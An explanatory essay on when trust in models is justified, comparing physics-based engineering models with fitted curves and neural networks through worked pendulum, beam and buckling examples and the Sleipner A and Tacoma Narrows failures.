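# Justified trust in learned models: how far empirical principles can replace physical theory

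## What is justified trust in a model, and when are its principles empirical?

In science and engineering, a model is an equation, computer program or physical replica that people use to work out how some part of the world will behave. Engineers use models to size bridge beams, forecasters to predict how high the sea will rise in a hurricane, and banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay. Nobody can check every answer against the world before acting on it, so using a model always involves some trust.

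For much of the history of engineering, the most trusted models came from physical theory. They were based on general laws, such as Newton's laws of motion, that scientists had already tested on many other systems. Since the 2010s, neural networks have also come into wide use. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. The particular way the network turns an input into an answer is not derived from any general law. Whether people can still have good reasons to rely on it is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, and the answer depends first on what "trust" means.

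### Trust, reliance and good reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* begins by distinguishing trust, an attitude that a person holds, from trustworthiness, a property of whoever or whatever the person trusts. It separates them because either can exist without the other, as when people trust frauds or distrust honest strangers.

Most philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance with something added. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the disagreement over what this "extra factor" is. Annette Baier thinks it is an expectation of goodwill, which is why a friend can betray us but a broken alarm clock can only disappoint us. Katherine Hawley thinks it is a commitment rather than goodwill. If a colleague habitually brings too much lunch to work, a co-worker may come to rely on the leftovers, but the colleague has made no commitment to share them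 and owes no apology when there are none.

On these accounts, nobody can trust a bridge or a neural network. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Paul Faulkner's more permissive view, which separates thick, interpersonal trust from predictive trust. Predictive trust means relying on something and believing that it will do what is needed. An engineer trusts a stress calculation in this sense, which is the one that matters for models. Questions about thick trust still matter, though. Durán and Pozzi mention a network that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with 95 per cent accuracy, and they argue that a judge who sentenced people on its output would violate due process however accurate it was.

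*Justified trust* here means relying on a system for a stated use, with good reasons to expect that it will perform as needed. Reliance alone doesn't require reasons, as when people sit down on a chair without thinking about it. Such reasons do not guarantee success. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. An engineer can have excellent evidence for a design that later fails, or guess at one that works.

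Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a program because its screens look polished. Making the program's predictions worse wouldn't change that trust, so the trust is unwarranted, even if the program happens to be good. Their proposed experiment is roughly to measure how far people trust a model, make the model worse or better, and then measure the trust again. The more the trust changes with the model's real quality, the more of it is warranted. This tests causes, whereas justification concerns reasons, but the two are close because a good reason for relying on a system would usually weaken if the system got worse.

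### A stated use at a stated cost of error

Philosophers commonly treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. Someone may reasonably trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after a child. Jacovi and colleagues apply this idea to machines by requiring an explicit "contract", a statement of what the model should do and in what context, before anyone discusses whether to trust it.

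Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives the most exact version. She counts a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given context of use, if people who use it in that context are very likely to achieve the purpose. The context includes the users, their method and the surrounding circumstances. Her example is a computer model whose purpose is to predict whether storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near, will pass a hazardous level at particular places on the US coast within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center who follow a set procedure, and the circumstances include a climate like today's and computers that have power. If any of these change, the model's adequacy must be assessed again. Parker also distinguishes this kind of adequacy from success in a single instance, which a poor model can achieve by luck.

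Parker doesn't specify how likely "very likely" is, and notes that the figure can vary with the importance of the purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned a similar idea into a procedure in its proposed framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. According to the Digital Medicine Society, the framework defines credibility as trust, established through evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The amount of checking depends on the model's risk. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* describes this risk as a combination of how much the model contributes relative to other evidence and how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be.

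BioSpace's *FDA's New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes a hypothetical case from the FDA in which a drug has a life-threatening side effect. A model scores each patient's risk, and low-risk patients go home while high-risk patients stay in hospital for observation. The model alone decides, and a mistake could kill a patient, so both factors are high. Weaker evidence might be enough if the hospital kept every patient in and used the scores only to choose whom a nurse should visit first. Someone could therefore be justified in trusting the same model for the second use but not for the first.

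### Three kinds of model on one range

A *theory-based model* derives from general laws that scientists tested independently of the system it describes. An *empirical rule* is a formula fitted to measurements of the behaviour it predicts, usually with few parameters (adjustable numbers) and a stated range. A *learned model* has many parameters, which an algorithm sets by fitting the model to data.

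All three are empirical in the broad sense that they rest on observation, as even Newton's laws do. In the narrower sense used here, the principles behind a model are empirical when the case for relying on the model rests on measurements of the same behaviour it will predict, and no independently tested law connects those measurements to new cases.

Few working models are purely theoretical or purely empirical. A storm-surge model solves the equations of fluid motion, which are about as well tested as any in physics, but it also uses a number for how strongly wind drags on water, which oceanographers obtain by fitting measurements. Image-recognition networks learn mostly from data, but the designers of many of them build in the assumption that a shape is the same shape wherever it appears in the picture, so the network does not have to learn this.

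### The pendulum, derived and fitted

A pendulum is a weight on a string, and its period *T* is the time it takes to swing out and back. Mechanics yields the period in a few lines. When a string of length *L* makes an angle θ with the vertical, gravity pulls the weight back along its arc with a force *mg* sin θ, where *m* is the mass and *g*, about 9.81 m/s², is the acceleration of a falling body. For small swings sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and Newton's second law becomes

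*L* d²θ/dt² = −*g*θ

The mass has cancelled. The solution is a steady oscillation with period

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

which comes to about 2.0 s for a length of 1 m. Nobody has to time a pendulum to get this far. The law of motion has its support from falling bodies, planets and machinery, and an experimenter can find *g* by dropping a ball.

Now take someone who knows no mechanics. She times five pendulums, of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 m, and looks for a curve that relates period to length. To keep the comparison clean, let her timings be perfect, so that they agree exactly with the formula above. She tries a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic, each time choosing the parameters that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Working the arithmetic through gives these results:

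| Curve | Fitted parameters | Largest error at the five measured lengths | Predicted period at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.06 s | 14.4 s |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.013 s | −43 s |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.002 s | 457 s |
| Formula from mechanics | none (*g* measured separately) | none, by assumption | 6.3 s |

The cubic fits her data very well, and at 0.5 m, a length she never measured, it misses the true period by only 0.0015 s. But at 10 m it gives a period of more than seven minutes, and the quadratic, which also fits her data well, gives a negative period. She can't detect these failures from her five measurements because the curves nearly coincide over the range she measured.

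If she had fitted a power law, *T* = *aL*ᵇ, she would have found *b* = 0.5 and the right answer at 10 m, with only two parameters. Perfect timings would show that this curve fits better than the cubic, but a hand-held stopwatch has errors much larger than 0.002 s, which would hide the difference. She would then be choosing the power law because it is simpler, which may well be a good reason but is not one the data provide.

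The person with the theory can justifiably predict that the 10 m pendulum will have a period of about 6.3 s, provided that the swing is small, the string is light and does not stretch, and the air hardly slows the weight. She can check each of these conditions. The person with the fitted cubic needs some further reason to think that the curve keeps its shape at 10 m before she can justifiably predict anything there. Between 0.2 and 1 m, their predictions are closer to equally justified. With real timings, the cubic could even deserve more trust in that range, because a curve fitted to real pendulums includes the effects of the string and the air.

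### How a learned model is fitted and tested

A neural network is more like the cubic than like the formula from mechanics. It differs from the cubic mainly in scale (the largest networks have billions of parameters, while the cubic has four) and in the kind of input, which may be a photograph or a page of text instead of a length.

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes the standard procedure for training a model. A developer collects *training data*, which are pairs of inputs and correct answers, such as emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". An algorithm then searches a large family of functions for one that matches the pairs. In a neural network, the search usually begins with random parameters. The algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct ones, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this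 a very large number of times.

A good score on the training data is weak evidence that a model can be trusted, because a flexible enough function can fit almost any data. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on new samples, which is called *overfitting*. In their simpler example, shifting one data point hardly moves a fitted straight line but may greatly change a polynomial of degree five.

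The usual remedy is a *held-out test*, a check on data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. If a developer looks at the test results, adjusts the model and tests again, the test data have now played a part in choosing the model, and the score tends to overstate its accuracy. Holding data back also leaves fewer examples for training. But if the test data are not used to fit or choose the model, and are a large enough random sample of the cases it will be used on, statistics supports the claim that the model's accuracy in use will probably be close to its accuracy on the test.

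The condition about random samples matters a lot. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced the training or test data and the conditions of use. The 10 m pendulum is an extreme case. Grote and colleagues describe a more ordinary one from COVID-19, in which the virus mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift, as when an epidemic forecast leads a government to change its lockdown rules, which changes the epidemic.

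A model can also score well by relying on a pattern that will not last. For example, one network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone can write down the cubic's four coefficients and work out its value at 10 m. A large network is harder to check this way because of its *opacity*, which means that people cannot follow how it gets from its input to its output. Durán and Pozzi distinguish several sources of opacity. One is human limitation, since no person or team could stop a deep neural network partway through a calculation, account for its whole state and work out the next step. Another is that the coding practices behind a system may be complex or proprietary. A third is that the quantities inside it may correspond to nothing recognisable in the world.

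### Reasons from workings and reasons from performance

Someone could have discovered the wolf classifier's flaw by finding that it responded to snow, or by testing it on huskies photographed in winter. Trust in a model can likewise be justified by how the model reaches its outputs or by how well it performs on tests. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind of trust intrinsic and the second extrinsic. They compare them to trusting one doctor because she cites respectable studies for her advice and another because she has a long record of correct diagnoses.

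Trust based on how a system works is justified only if people understand its actual process and already have some idea of what a sound process would be. A layman may fully understand a simple decision procedure for an expert task without gaining any reason to trust it. Trust based on performance requires a trustworthy test, which must resemble the conditions of use and produce scores that measure what the user cares about.

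Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the second kind is not enough on its own. He imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests. In his view, these tests show only that it works for those 120 pairs, since any other entry in the table might be wrong. He thinks people trust a pocket calculator because a manageable theory of how it multiplies proves that it works for every pair, and the tests confirm the theory. On his account, there is no such theory for a neural network, and passing a test shows only that the network works on that test.

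Taken literally, this is too strong. If the 120 pairs were a random sample of the pairs people will actually enter, a table with one wrong entry in twenty would pass all the tests only about twice in a thousand attempts. Passing is therefore evidence about how often the program errs in that use, though not about any particular pair. It also does not rule out rarer faults, since a table with one wrong entry in a hundred would pass about three times in ten, and it no longer applies if users start entering larger numbers. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that reliability is enough to justify belief in an opaque algorithm's output, a position called computational reliabilism.

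The two kinds of reason also depend on each other. The pendulum formula is a reason from workings, but people believe the law of motion behind it because its predictions have come true for many other systems. The woman with the stopwatch has only performance to go on, but she still needs some reason to think that the next pendulum between 0.2 and 1 m will behave like the five she timed.

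## Why do engineers trust systems built on physical theory?

Someone who knows mechanics would probably still time a new pendulum before relying on it, but she would learn more from the result than the woman with the fitted curve would. If a 1 m pendulum takes 2.0 s to swing out and back, as the formula predicts, the string is probably light enough and the swing small enough for the formula to apply, and she can use it for lengths she has never timed. Engineers rely on new machines and structures in much the same way, testing a device in a few conditions and then making claims about many others.

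### Testing the theory of a device

Worden calls an engineer's understanding of a device an *input-output theory*, a theory that gives the expected output for any set of inputs. The engineer tests the device to check the theory, and if a test goes badly she changes the theory or the device. As with the pocket calculator, passed tests matter mainly because they support the theory, which also covers situations nobody has tested. It can support negative claims too, such as that a certain kind of failure will almost never happen. A safety case, the documented argument that a device is safe enough to use, needs such claims because it must put an upper limit on the risk.

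Worden uses a "Bayesian balance" to decide whether a theory deserves belief. He names it after Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. The balance compares the information needed to state the theory with the information in the data it accounts for, both measured in bits. There is reason to believe the theory only if the data contain more information than the theory. A list of the periods of a thousand pendulums has a balance of about zero, because writing it down takes as much information as it explains. The pendulum formula accounts for all thousand periods and fits on one line. By the same reasoning, a complicated device with a complicated theory needs more testing than a simple one.

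The balance is hard to calculate because the length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. A new device has had few tests of its own, but the evidence for it doesn't all have to come from those tests. The laws of mechanics already have a huge positive balance from other systems, and describing a new beam adds only a few facts to them, such as its length, shape and material. A handful of tests may be enough to support those facts.

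Worden illustrates a useful theory with a steam locomotive. The machine is complex, but it runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so its safety case can ignore how it would behave in streets, in fields or on beaches. This one simple property rules out a vast number of cases, and the engineer can use it without understanding every valve. The property doesn't help with the boiler, which can burst as easily on the rails as off them and needs its own theory.

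### A beam, worked through

A cantilever is a beam with support at one end only, like a diving board. Suppose a steel bar sticks out 2 m from a wall, and someone hangs a load of 1 kN, roughly the weight of 100 kg, from the free end. The bar is most likely to give way at the wall, where the load has the most leverage. The turning effect there, or bending moment, is the force times the distance:

*M* = *FL* = 1 kN × 2 m = 2 kN·m

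Bending stretches the top of the bar and squeezes the bottom. The greatest stress, or force per unit of area, is the moment divided by the *section modulus W*, which depends only on the shape of the cross-section. A solid bar 24 mm wide and 100 mm deep has a section modulus of 40 cm³, so

σ = *M*/*W* = 2,000 N·m ÷ 0.00004 m³ = 50 MPa

If the steel starts to deform permanently at 250 MPa, its yield stress, the margin is a factor of 250/50 = 5.

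| Part of the calculation | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bending moment | 2 kN·m | Theory: forces and moments on a body at rest must balance |
| Stress formula | σ = *M*/*W* | Theory: the same balance, Hooke's law, and the assumption that flat cross-sections stay flat |
| Section modulus | 40 cm³ | Geometry and a tape measure |
| Yield stress | 250 MPa | Tests on samples of the steel |
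| Load | 1 kN | An estimate of the use, or a figure set by a code |
| Smallest acceptable factor | about 1.5 to 1.7 | Convention |

Under Hooke's law, a material stretches in proportion to the force on it, as long as the force is not too large. The yield stress has no such derivation, so laboratories pull samples of steel until they yield, and designers commonly use a value that only 5 per cent of samples would fall below. Taras (2021) gives customary safety factors for steel of around 1.7 in about 1950 and 1.5 to 1.7 in about 1970, before codes moved to separate factors for loads and materials. With a required safety factor of 1.7, this bar could carry about 2.9 kN.

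The calculation also leaves out the bar's own weight, about 38 kg, which adds roughly 9 MPa of stress at the wall and reduces the safety factor to 4.2. The theory covers this weight, so leaving it out would be the analyst's mistake.

The engineer can check much of this at once by applying the 1 kN load and measuring how far the free end drops. Steel has a stiffness of about 200 GPa, so the theory predicts a drop of 6.7 mm. If the measurement matches, the wall is probably holding the bar firmly and the dimensions are probably right. She can then calculate the stress at any point along the bar for any other load, up to the yield stress. If the end drops by 9 mm, something is wrong, perhaps a fixing that turns slightly. The test can't confirm the yield stress, because weak and strong steels bend by almost the same amount until they yield, so she still depends on the samples for that.

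### How far regulators accept calculation

Aviation regulators accept this sort of reasoning, with conditions. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Proof of Structure* (2014), manufacturers can rarely prove an aircraft's strength by tests alone, so most of the evidence comes from analysis. Since the early 1940s, the rules have allowed analysis only for types of structure for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. The FAA accepts standard formulas where the path of the load through the structure is clear, but it considers computer analysis of complex modern structures reliable only if full-scale tests have validated it.

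The amount of new testing depends on how much the design has changed. A new kind of structure normally needs tests up to its ultimate load, which is the highest load expected in service multiplied by a safety factor. A heavier version of an existing aircraft, with thicker parts and larger fasteners but much the same layout and materials, may need no new tests. The manufacturer has to investigate any disagreement between test and analysis, even if the structure survived. This fits Worden's account, since a wing that passes the test for reasons nobody predicted still casts doubt on the theory.

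Regulators ask for a record of success with the particular method of applying the laws of mechanics, and don't treat the laws alone as sufficient. So the case for trusting a calculated wing is partly empirical in the narrower sense, because it includes measurements of wings.

### Solving the equations and choosing them

A whole aircraft or oil platform is too complex to analyze with a one-line formula, so engineers usually use the *finite element method*, which models the structure as thousands or millions of small connected pieces. Each piece can deform only in simple ways, so a computer can solve for all of them together. Smaller pieces generally bring the answer closer to the exact solution of the equations but take longer to compute.

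This adds another source of error, so engineers make two separate checks. *Verification* checks that the computer has solved the equations correctly, and *validation* checks that the results match the world well enough for the intended use. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) describes a 2006 guide from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that puts verification first and ties validation to one model and one intended use. The order matters because errors in an unverified solution may happen to cancel errors in the equations, making the results match an experiment, and that match won't carry over to the next case.

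*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes both checks from calibration, in which people adjust uncertain quantities, such as a material constant, until the model fits the observations. They cannot then use those observations to validate the model, for the same reason that developers need to test a learned model on held-out data.

Engineers can verify an approximate solution even if nobody knows the exact one. Scientific American's *How the Math of Cracks Can Make Planes, Bridges and Dams Safer* explains one method. Engineers put the approximate solution into the equations and measure what is left over, which would be zero for an exact solution. They can also look for places where the calculated stress jumps between neighbouring pieces, since real stresses vary smoothly. Developers of a network fitted only to data can verify that the training program runs as they intended,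 but they have no independent equation that the network's answers must satisfy.

The loss of a Norwegian platform in 1991 is a strong reason to doubt that engineers could worry less about verification, as some philosophers think. *Grounds for trust* (2019) attributes to Margaret Morrison, a philosopher of science, the view that validation matters more than verification in judging whether a simulation is reliable. If the results match the world, how the computer got them may not seem to matter much.

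### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes its base as a concrete structure 110 m high, made of 24 hollow cells. Small triangular shafts called tricells lay between the cells, where their inner walls met. The tricells were open at the top and filled with water once the base was deep enough, so their walls had to withstand the pressure of the sea.

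On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck, when the water pressure would be greatest. A tricell wall broke, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. Lindberg reports in *Sleipner A GBS* that the base sank about 18 minutes later, after all 22 people on board had got off unhurt. Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

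The designers had analysed the structure as 23,000 finite elements. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that investigators at Statoil, the field's operator, found that this analysis had put the shear forces around the point of failure at only 53 per cent of their correct values. Shear forces tend to slide one part of a wall past the next.

A hand calculation would have exposed the error. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, points out that water presses evenly along the wall, so by symmetry each end carries half the total. If a wall 5 m long resists one unit of force per metre, the shear at each end is 2.5 units. An answer of 1.3 units, about 53 per cent of that, is plainly wrong. The designers apparently never checked this. When NAFEMS analysed a simplified tricell with a coarse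 mesh (few, large pieces), one common way of extracting the forces even gave a shear with the wrong sign on one side of the critical section. According to Scientific American, estimating the error would almost certainly have alerted the engineers.

So the laws of balance were sound, but the designers solved them badly. The Tacoma Narrows bridge, by contrast, fell in 1940 because its designers had left out certain wind effects. The Sleipner designers also used a rule from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that overestimated the wall's strength in shear. By this rule, the wall would have held until the water pressure reached a head (an equivalent depth of water) of 120 m, but it broke at about 65 m. The wall needed to withstand 70 m safely, or 105 m with a safety factor of 1.5, so it would have passed under the code's rule even with the safety factor. Statoil's investigators also concluded that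 correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, but their reason was that the joint needed a separate, detailed analysis.

Better theory gave the right answer, but only after the wall had failed. Collins and Vecchio's group at the University of Toronto had developed its own model of reinforced concrete from laboratory experiments. The model's first run on the tricell gave a failure at 62 m. The researchers already knew of the failure, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast, but they did not choose the result from many attempts. The builder also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that these tests confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

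This case bears on Morrison's view. The software had helped to design earlier platforms of the same type, and their success was a kind of validation. But that success could not show that the mesh was fine enough at this joint in this structure, which verification could have shown before anyone poured the concrete.

The engineers designed the replacement with slide-rule-era methods, and most of it was standing before the new computer results arrived. It went to sea in 1993. Its success does not prove that the hand calculations were accurate, because the designers also added safety margins and much more steel, as Lindberg notes.

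Engineers have made similar mistakes since Sleipner. In 2022 a large aerospace company asked four contractors to predict how a crack would grow. Scientific American reports that three of them predicted it would grow much more slowly than measured. In other similar exercises, errors often came from an analyst's assumptions or choice of elements rather than the code.

### What would remain without the theory

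People had reasons besides mechanics to trust Sleipner A. The project had safety factors, a national code, formal quality assurance, a builder with a great deal to lose and earlier platforms as precedent. None of these stopped the error, which raises the question of how much trust any of them could justify without physical theory.

A safety margin protects against variation that engineers expect, such as a weak batch of steel or an unusually heavy load. At Sleipner the true shear force was about 1.9 times the calculated one, more than a safety factor of 1.5 can absorb. The designers could not make the walls much thicker, because the structure had to float. Calgaro and Gulvanessian explain in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* that the European codes set a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability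 of about 1 in 14,000. They call such figures notional, because actual failure rates depend mainly on human error.

Someone who knows no mechanics could still create a margin by loading a bridge with twice its normal traffic. The FAA allows manufacturers to prove strength by tests alone if the tests cover every critical load. For metal parts with only one load path, manufacturers may allow for variation in the material by raising the flight loads in the test by 15 per cent. But they need mechanics to decide which loads are critical. They also need some mechanics to know that a wing that held a heavy load will hold a lighter one, and a margin is meaningless without this kind of ordering from easier to harder cases.

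Without theory, inspection would still have some value, because anyone can see a large crack. Theory helps inspectors look in the right places, usually near corners and edges, and estimate how soon they must look again. Inspection that only compared the concrete with the drawings could not have saved Sleipner A, since Statoil found no record of building faults that could have caused the accident.

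Parts of the codes would also survive. The main European code states that its safety factors come mostly from long experience of building, so it could still guide people who wanted to repeat what had worked before. But the Norwegian shear rule is a warning against trusting a formula merely because it is in a code.

Liability is much older than structural theory. The Code of Hammurabi, from about 1760 BC, prescribed death for a builder whose badly made house collapsed and killed its owner. Such a law gives builders a strong reason to be careful, and perhaps to stick to familiar designs, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. At Sleipner, the builder and its partner Aker paid NOK 340 million to settle a claim from insurers and others, without admitting liability. The settlement moved some of the cost of the error to them, but the risk of such claims had not prevented the error.

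The record of similar structures would probably be the most useful evidence. Calgaro and Gulvanessian give a yearly risk of death from structural failure in the UK of 0.14 per million people, against 300 per million for road accidents in the United States. The figures come from different countries, but that can't explain so large a gap. Such structures are very safe, so someone who knew no physics could reasonably rely on another of the same kind. But deciding what counts as the same kind is difficult. The FAA compares loads, internal stresses, the arrangement of the parts and the materials, and we know from mechanics that these features are relevant. Without mechanics, a builder would have to judge similarity largely by appearance and past practice, and by those standards Sleipner A, which sank, was similar to earlier platforms.

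## How do engineers know where a physical theory stops holding?

An engineer who knows mechanics can tell which differences between two structures matter. She also needs to know when to stop using a formula, because every formula has *validity limits*, conditions beyond which it is no longer accurate enough for its intended use. Engineers find these limits by examining a theory's assumptions, comparing the theory with a more general one, or observing failures.

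### Limits in the assumptions

The pendulum formula, *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), depends on replacing sin θ with θ. A closer approximation is θ − θ³/6, so anyone who can derive the formula can also work out what the shortcut costs. At the end of a swing, the force pulling the weight back is weaker than the simplified force by a fraction of about θ²/6. The difference shrinks towards the middle, and over a whole swing it has the same effect as weakening the force by θ²/8 throughout. The period varies with the inverse square root of the force, so it lengthens by half that fraction:

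*T* ≈ 2π√(*L*/*g*) × (1 + θ²/16)

Here θ is the largest angle of the swing, in radians. The correction is about 0.8 per cent at 20° and 7 per cent at 60°. Whether 0.8 per cent matters depends on the use. The correction adds only 0.015 s to the period of a 1 m pendulum, which someone with a stopwatch would hardly notice, but a clock designed with the simple formula would lose about 11 minutes a day if its pendulum swung to 20°.

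Other limits are more dangerous. If someone presses on the ends of a plastic ruler, it suddenly bows sideways, which engineers call buckling. Leonhard Euler worked out in 1744 when a slender column will do this. Where the column has bowed sideways by a distance *y*, the load *P* has a leverage of *y*, so the bending moment is *Py*. The column resists with its stiffness *E* times a number *I* that depends on the shape of its cross-section, and the two balance when

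*EI* d²*y*/d*x*² = −*Py*

where *x* is the distance along the column. If the ends are free to turn, the smallest load that can hold the column in a bowed shape is π²*EI*/*L*². Dividing by the area of the cross-section gives the buckling stress:

σ = π²*E*/λ²

The slenderness λ is the column's length divided by its radius of gyration, which measures how far the material spreads from the centre of the cross-section.

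The derivation of this formula assumes Hooke's law, which steel stops obeying at about its yield stress. The formula can therefore hold only while the stress it predicts is below the yield stress, even though the yield stress does not appear in it. For steel with a stiffness of 200 GPa and a yield stress of 250 MPa, the predicted stress equals the yield stress at λ = π√(200,000/250), or about 89. The table applies the formula to a solid steel rod 20 mm thick, which would yield at 79 kN whatever its length.

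| Length | Slenderness | Buckling stress by Euler's formula | Buckling load by Euler's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 200 | 49 MPa | 15.5 kN |
| 0.5 m | 100 | 197 MPa | 62 kN |
| 0.25 m | 50 | 790 MPa | 248 kN |

For the shortest rod, the formula gives more than three times the load at which the steel would yield. An engineer can calculate this before loading any rod, using the rod's measured dimensions and the data for the steel.

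The figure of 89 is still too low, because real columns are never perfectly straight and many that are somewhat more slender also fail below Euler's stress. J. B. Johnson's empirical formula for shorter columns, published in 1893, replaces Euler's below a slenderness of about 126 for this steel. At 89 it gives a stress of 188 MPa instead of 250 MPa. Engineers could work out from the assumptions where Euler's formula must fail, but they needed tests to find where it starts to go wrong.

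### Limits from a wider theory

Newton's laws contain no top speed, so nobody could have found their limit at high speeds by checking for a dropped term. It became calculable in 1905, when Albert Einstein published the special theory of relativity. In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass *m* and speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*². In relativity, with *c* as the speed of light, the energy is

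½*mv*² × (1 + ¾*v*²/*c*² + smaller terms)

An object's true kinetic energy is about 0.75 per cent higher than Newton's formula gives at a tenth of the speed of light, and 24 per cent higher at half the speed of light. For an airliner flying at 250 m/s, the difference is about one part in two trillion, so aircraft designers can ignore it.

Engineers before 1905 could not make this calculation, but they were justified in trusting Newtonian mechanics for their own work. By 1890, mechanics had worked for machines, cannonballs and planets, and the Earth goes round the Sun about a thousand times faster than an express train. Someone designing a locomotive was therefore well within the range of speeds at which people had tested the laws. The trust was also well-grounded, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's sense, because the laws really were accurate enough for locomotives.

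The belief that Newton's laws held at every speed is harder to defend. One could call it justified but false, because the laws had succeeded for two centuries. But the Earth moves at only a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and success up to that speed is weak evidence about speeds thousands of times higher. There was also direct evidence against the belief shortly before 1905, when Walter Kaufmann found that fast electrons behaved as if their mass increased with speed. For an electron at nine tenths of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives less than a third of the true kinetic energy. The same theory therefore deserved trust for locomotives but not for fast electrons, which is consistent with Parker's idea of adequacy for a purpose.

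Before 1905, people knew the speeds at which Newtonian mechanics had worked but not where it would stop working, and in that respect it was like a fitted curve. It still deserved far more trust than the cubic fitted to five pendulums, because it had correctly predicted the behaviour of a great many systems that weren't used to set its parameters.

### Tacoma Narrows

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge, in Washington State, relied on a theory that had also worked many times. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) traces this *deflection theory* to the Austrian engineer Josef Melan. The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables, and older designs used deep trusses (stiff frameworks along the road) to stop the deck from bending under traffic. Melan realised that the cables and the deck carry the load together. A heavy deck pulls the cables so tight that traffic hardly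 changes their shape, so a long, heavy bridge needs less stiffening.

Leon Moisseiff applied the theory to New York's Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909, and later advised on several of the largest American suspension bridges. For the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the state's engineer Clark Eldridge had designed trusses 7.6 m deep and estimated the cost at $11 million. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 2.4 m deep and promised a bridge for $7 million. The proportions below come from the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

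| Bridge | Completed | Central span | Depth of stiffening to span | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 1,280 m | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx–Whitestone | 1939 | 701 m | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 853 m | 1:350 | 1:72 |

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November, in a wind of about 68 km/h. Its deck had been rising and falling in waves that morning. Then it began to twist, tilting up to 45° one way and then the other about 12 times a minute, until it broke up. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the conclusions of the federal board that investigated. The board found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, and that rigidity against static forces does not guarantee rigidity against dynamic ones.

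Designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push. A simplified equation for the twisting of a deck shows what this leaves out:

*J* d²φ/dt² + (*c* − *a*) dφ/dt + *k*φ = *M*

Here φ is the angle of twist, *J* the deck's resistance to being spun faster or slower, *k* its stiffness, *M* the steady turning effect of the wind, and *c* (no longer the speed of light) the damping that makes swings die away. The remaining term, *a*, represents wind forces that the deck's own movement creates, and depends on the wind speed and the deck's shape. A static calculation keeps only *k*φ = *M*. But if *a* is greater than *c*, each swing is larger than the one before, however small the first one was. Engineers call this *torsional flutter*. A static load test cannot reveal it, because flutter occurs only when the deck is moving.

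Flutter is the usual explanation for the collapse, though it is disputed. Many textbooks blamed resonance, in which gusts match a bridge's natural frequency, but APS, the American physicists' society, notes that the federal investigators had called this improbable. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) says that no explanation based on wind forces has unanimous support and proposes one based on the structure's own nonlinear behaviour. Under any of these explanations, the design calculation left out a kind of motion to which a long, light, narrow and shallow deck was unusually prone.

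### Why earlier bridges had not exposed the gap

Earlier designers had kept this motion small without needing to calculate it. According to WSDOT, ten suspension bridges collapsed or were significantly damaged in windstorms between 1818 and 1889. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied these failures and stiffened his decks with trusses and extra stays. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, explains that this worked so well that by the 1900s designers had probably stopped thinking about the danger. The deflection theory then gave them a reason to leave out the stiffening. The good record of stiff, heavy bridges was therefore poor evidence that a light, flexible one would be safe.

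The bridge's movement in the wind was also a warning. It was noticeable during construction, and drivers nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. Griggs cites a newspaper report in which Eldridge said the movement was safe because the central span could rise and fall by 3 m or more as the temperature changed, so a bounce of about 1.2 m would not strain it. This reasoning was sensible for slow movement, but Eldridge used it to dismiss evidence that a static analysis was no longer enough. Engineers tested a model at the University of Washington and had ordered steel for changes to the deck, but the bridge fell before they could make the changes.

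### Is there a pattern of overextended designs?

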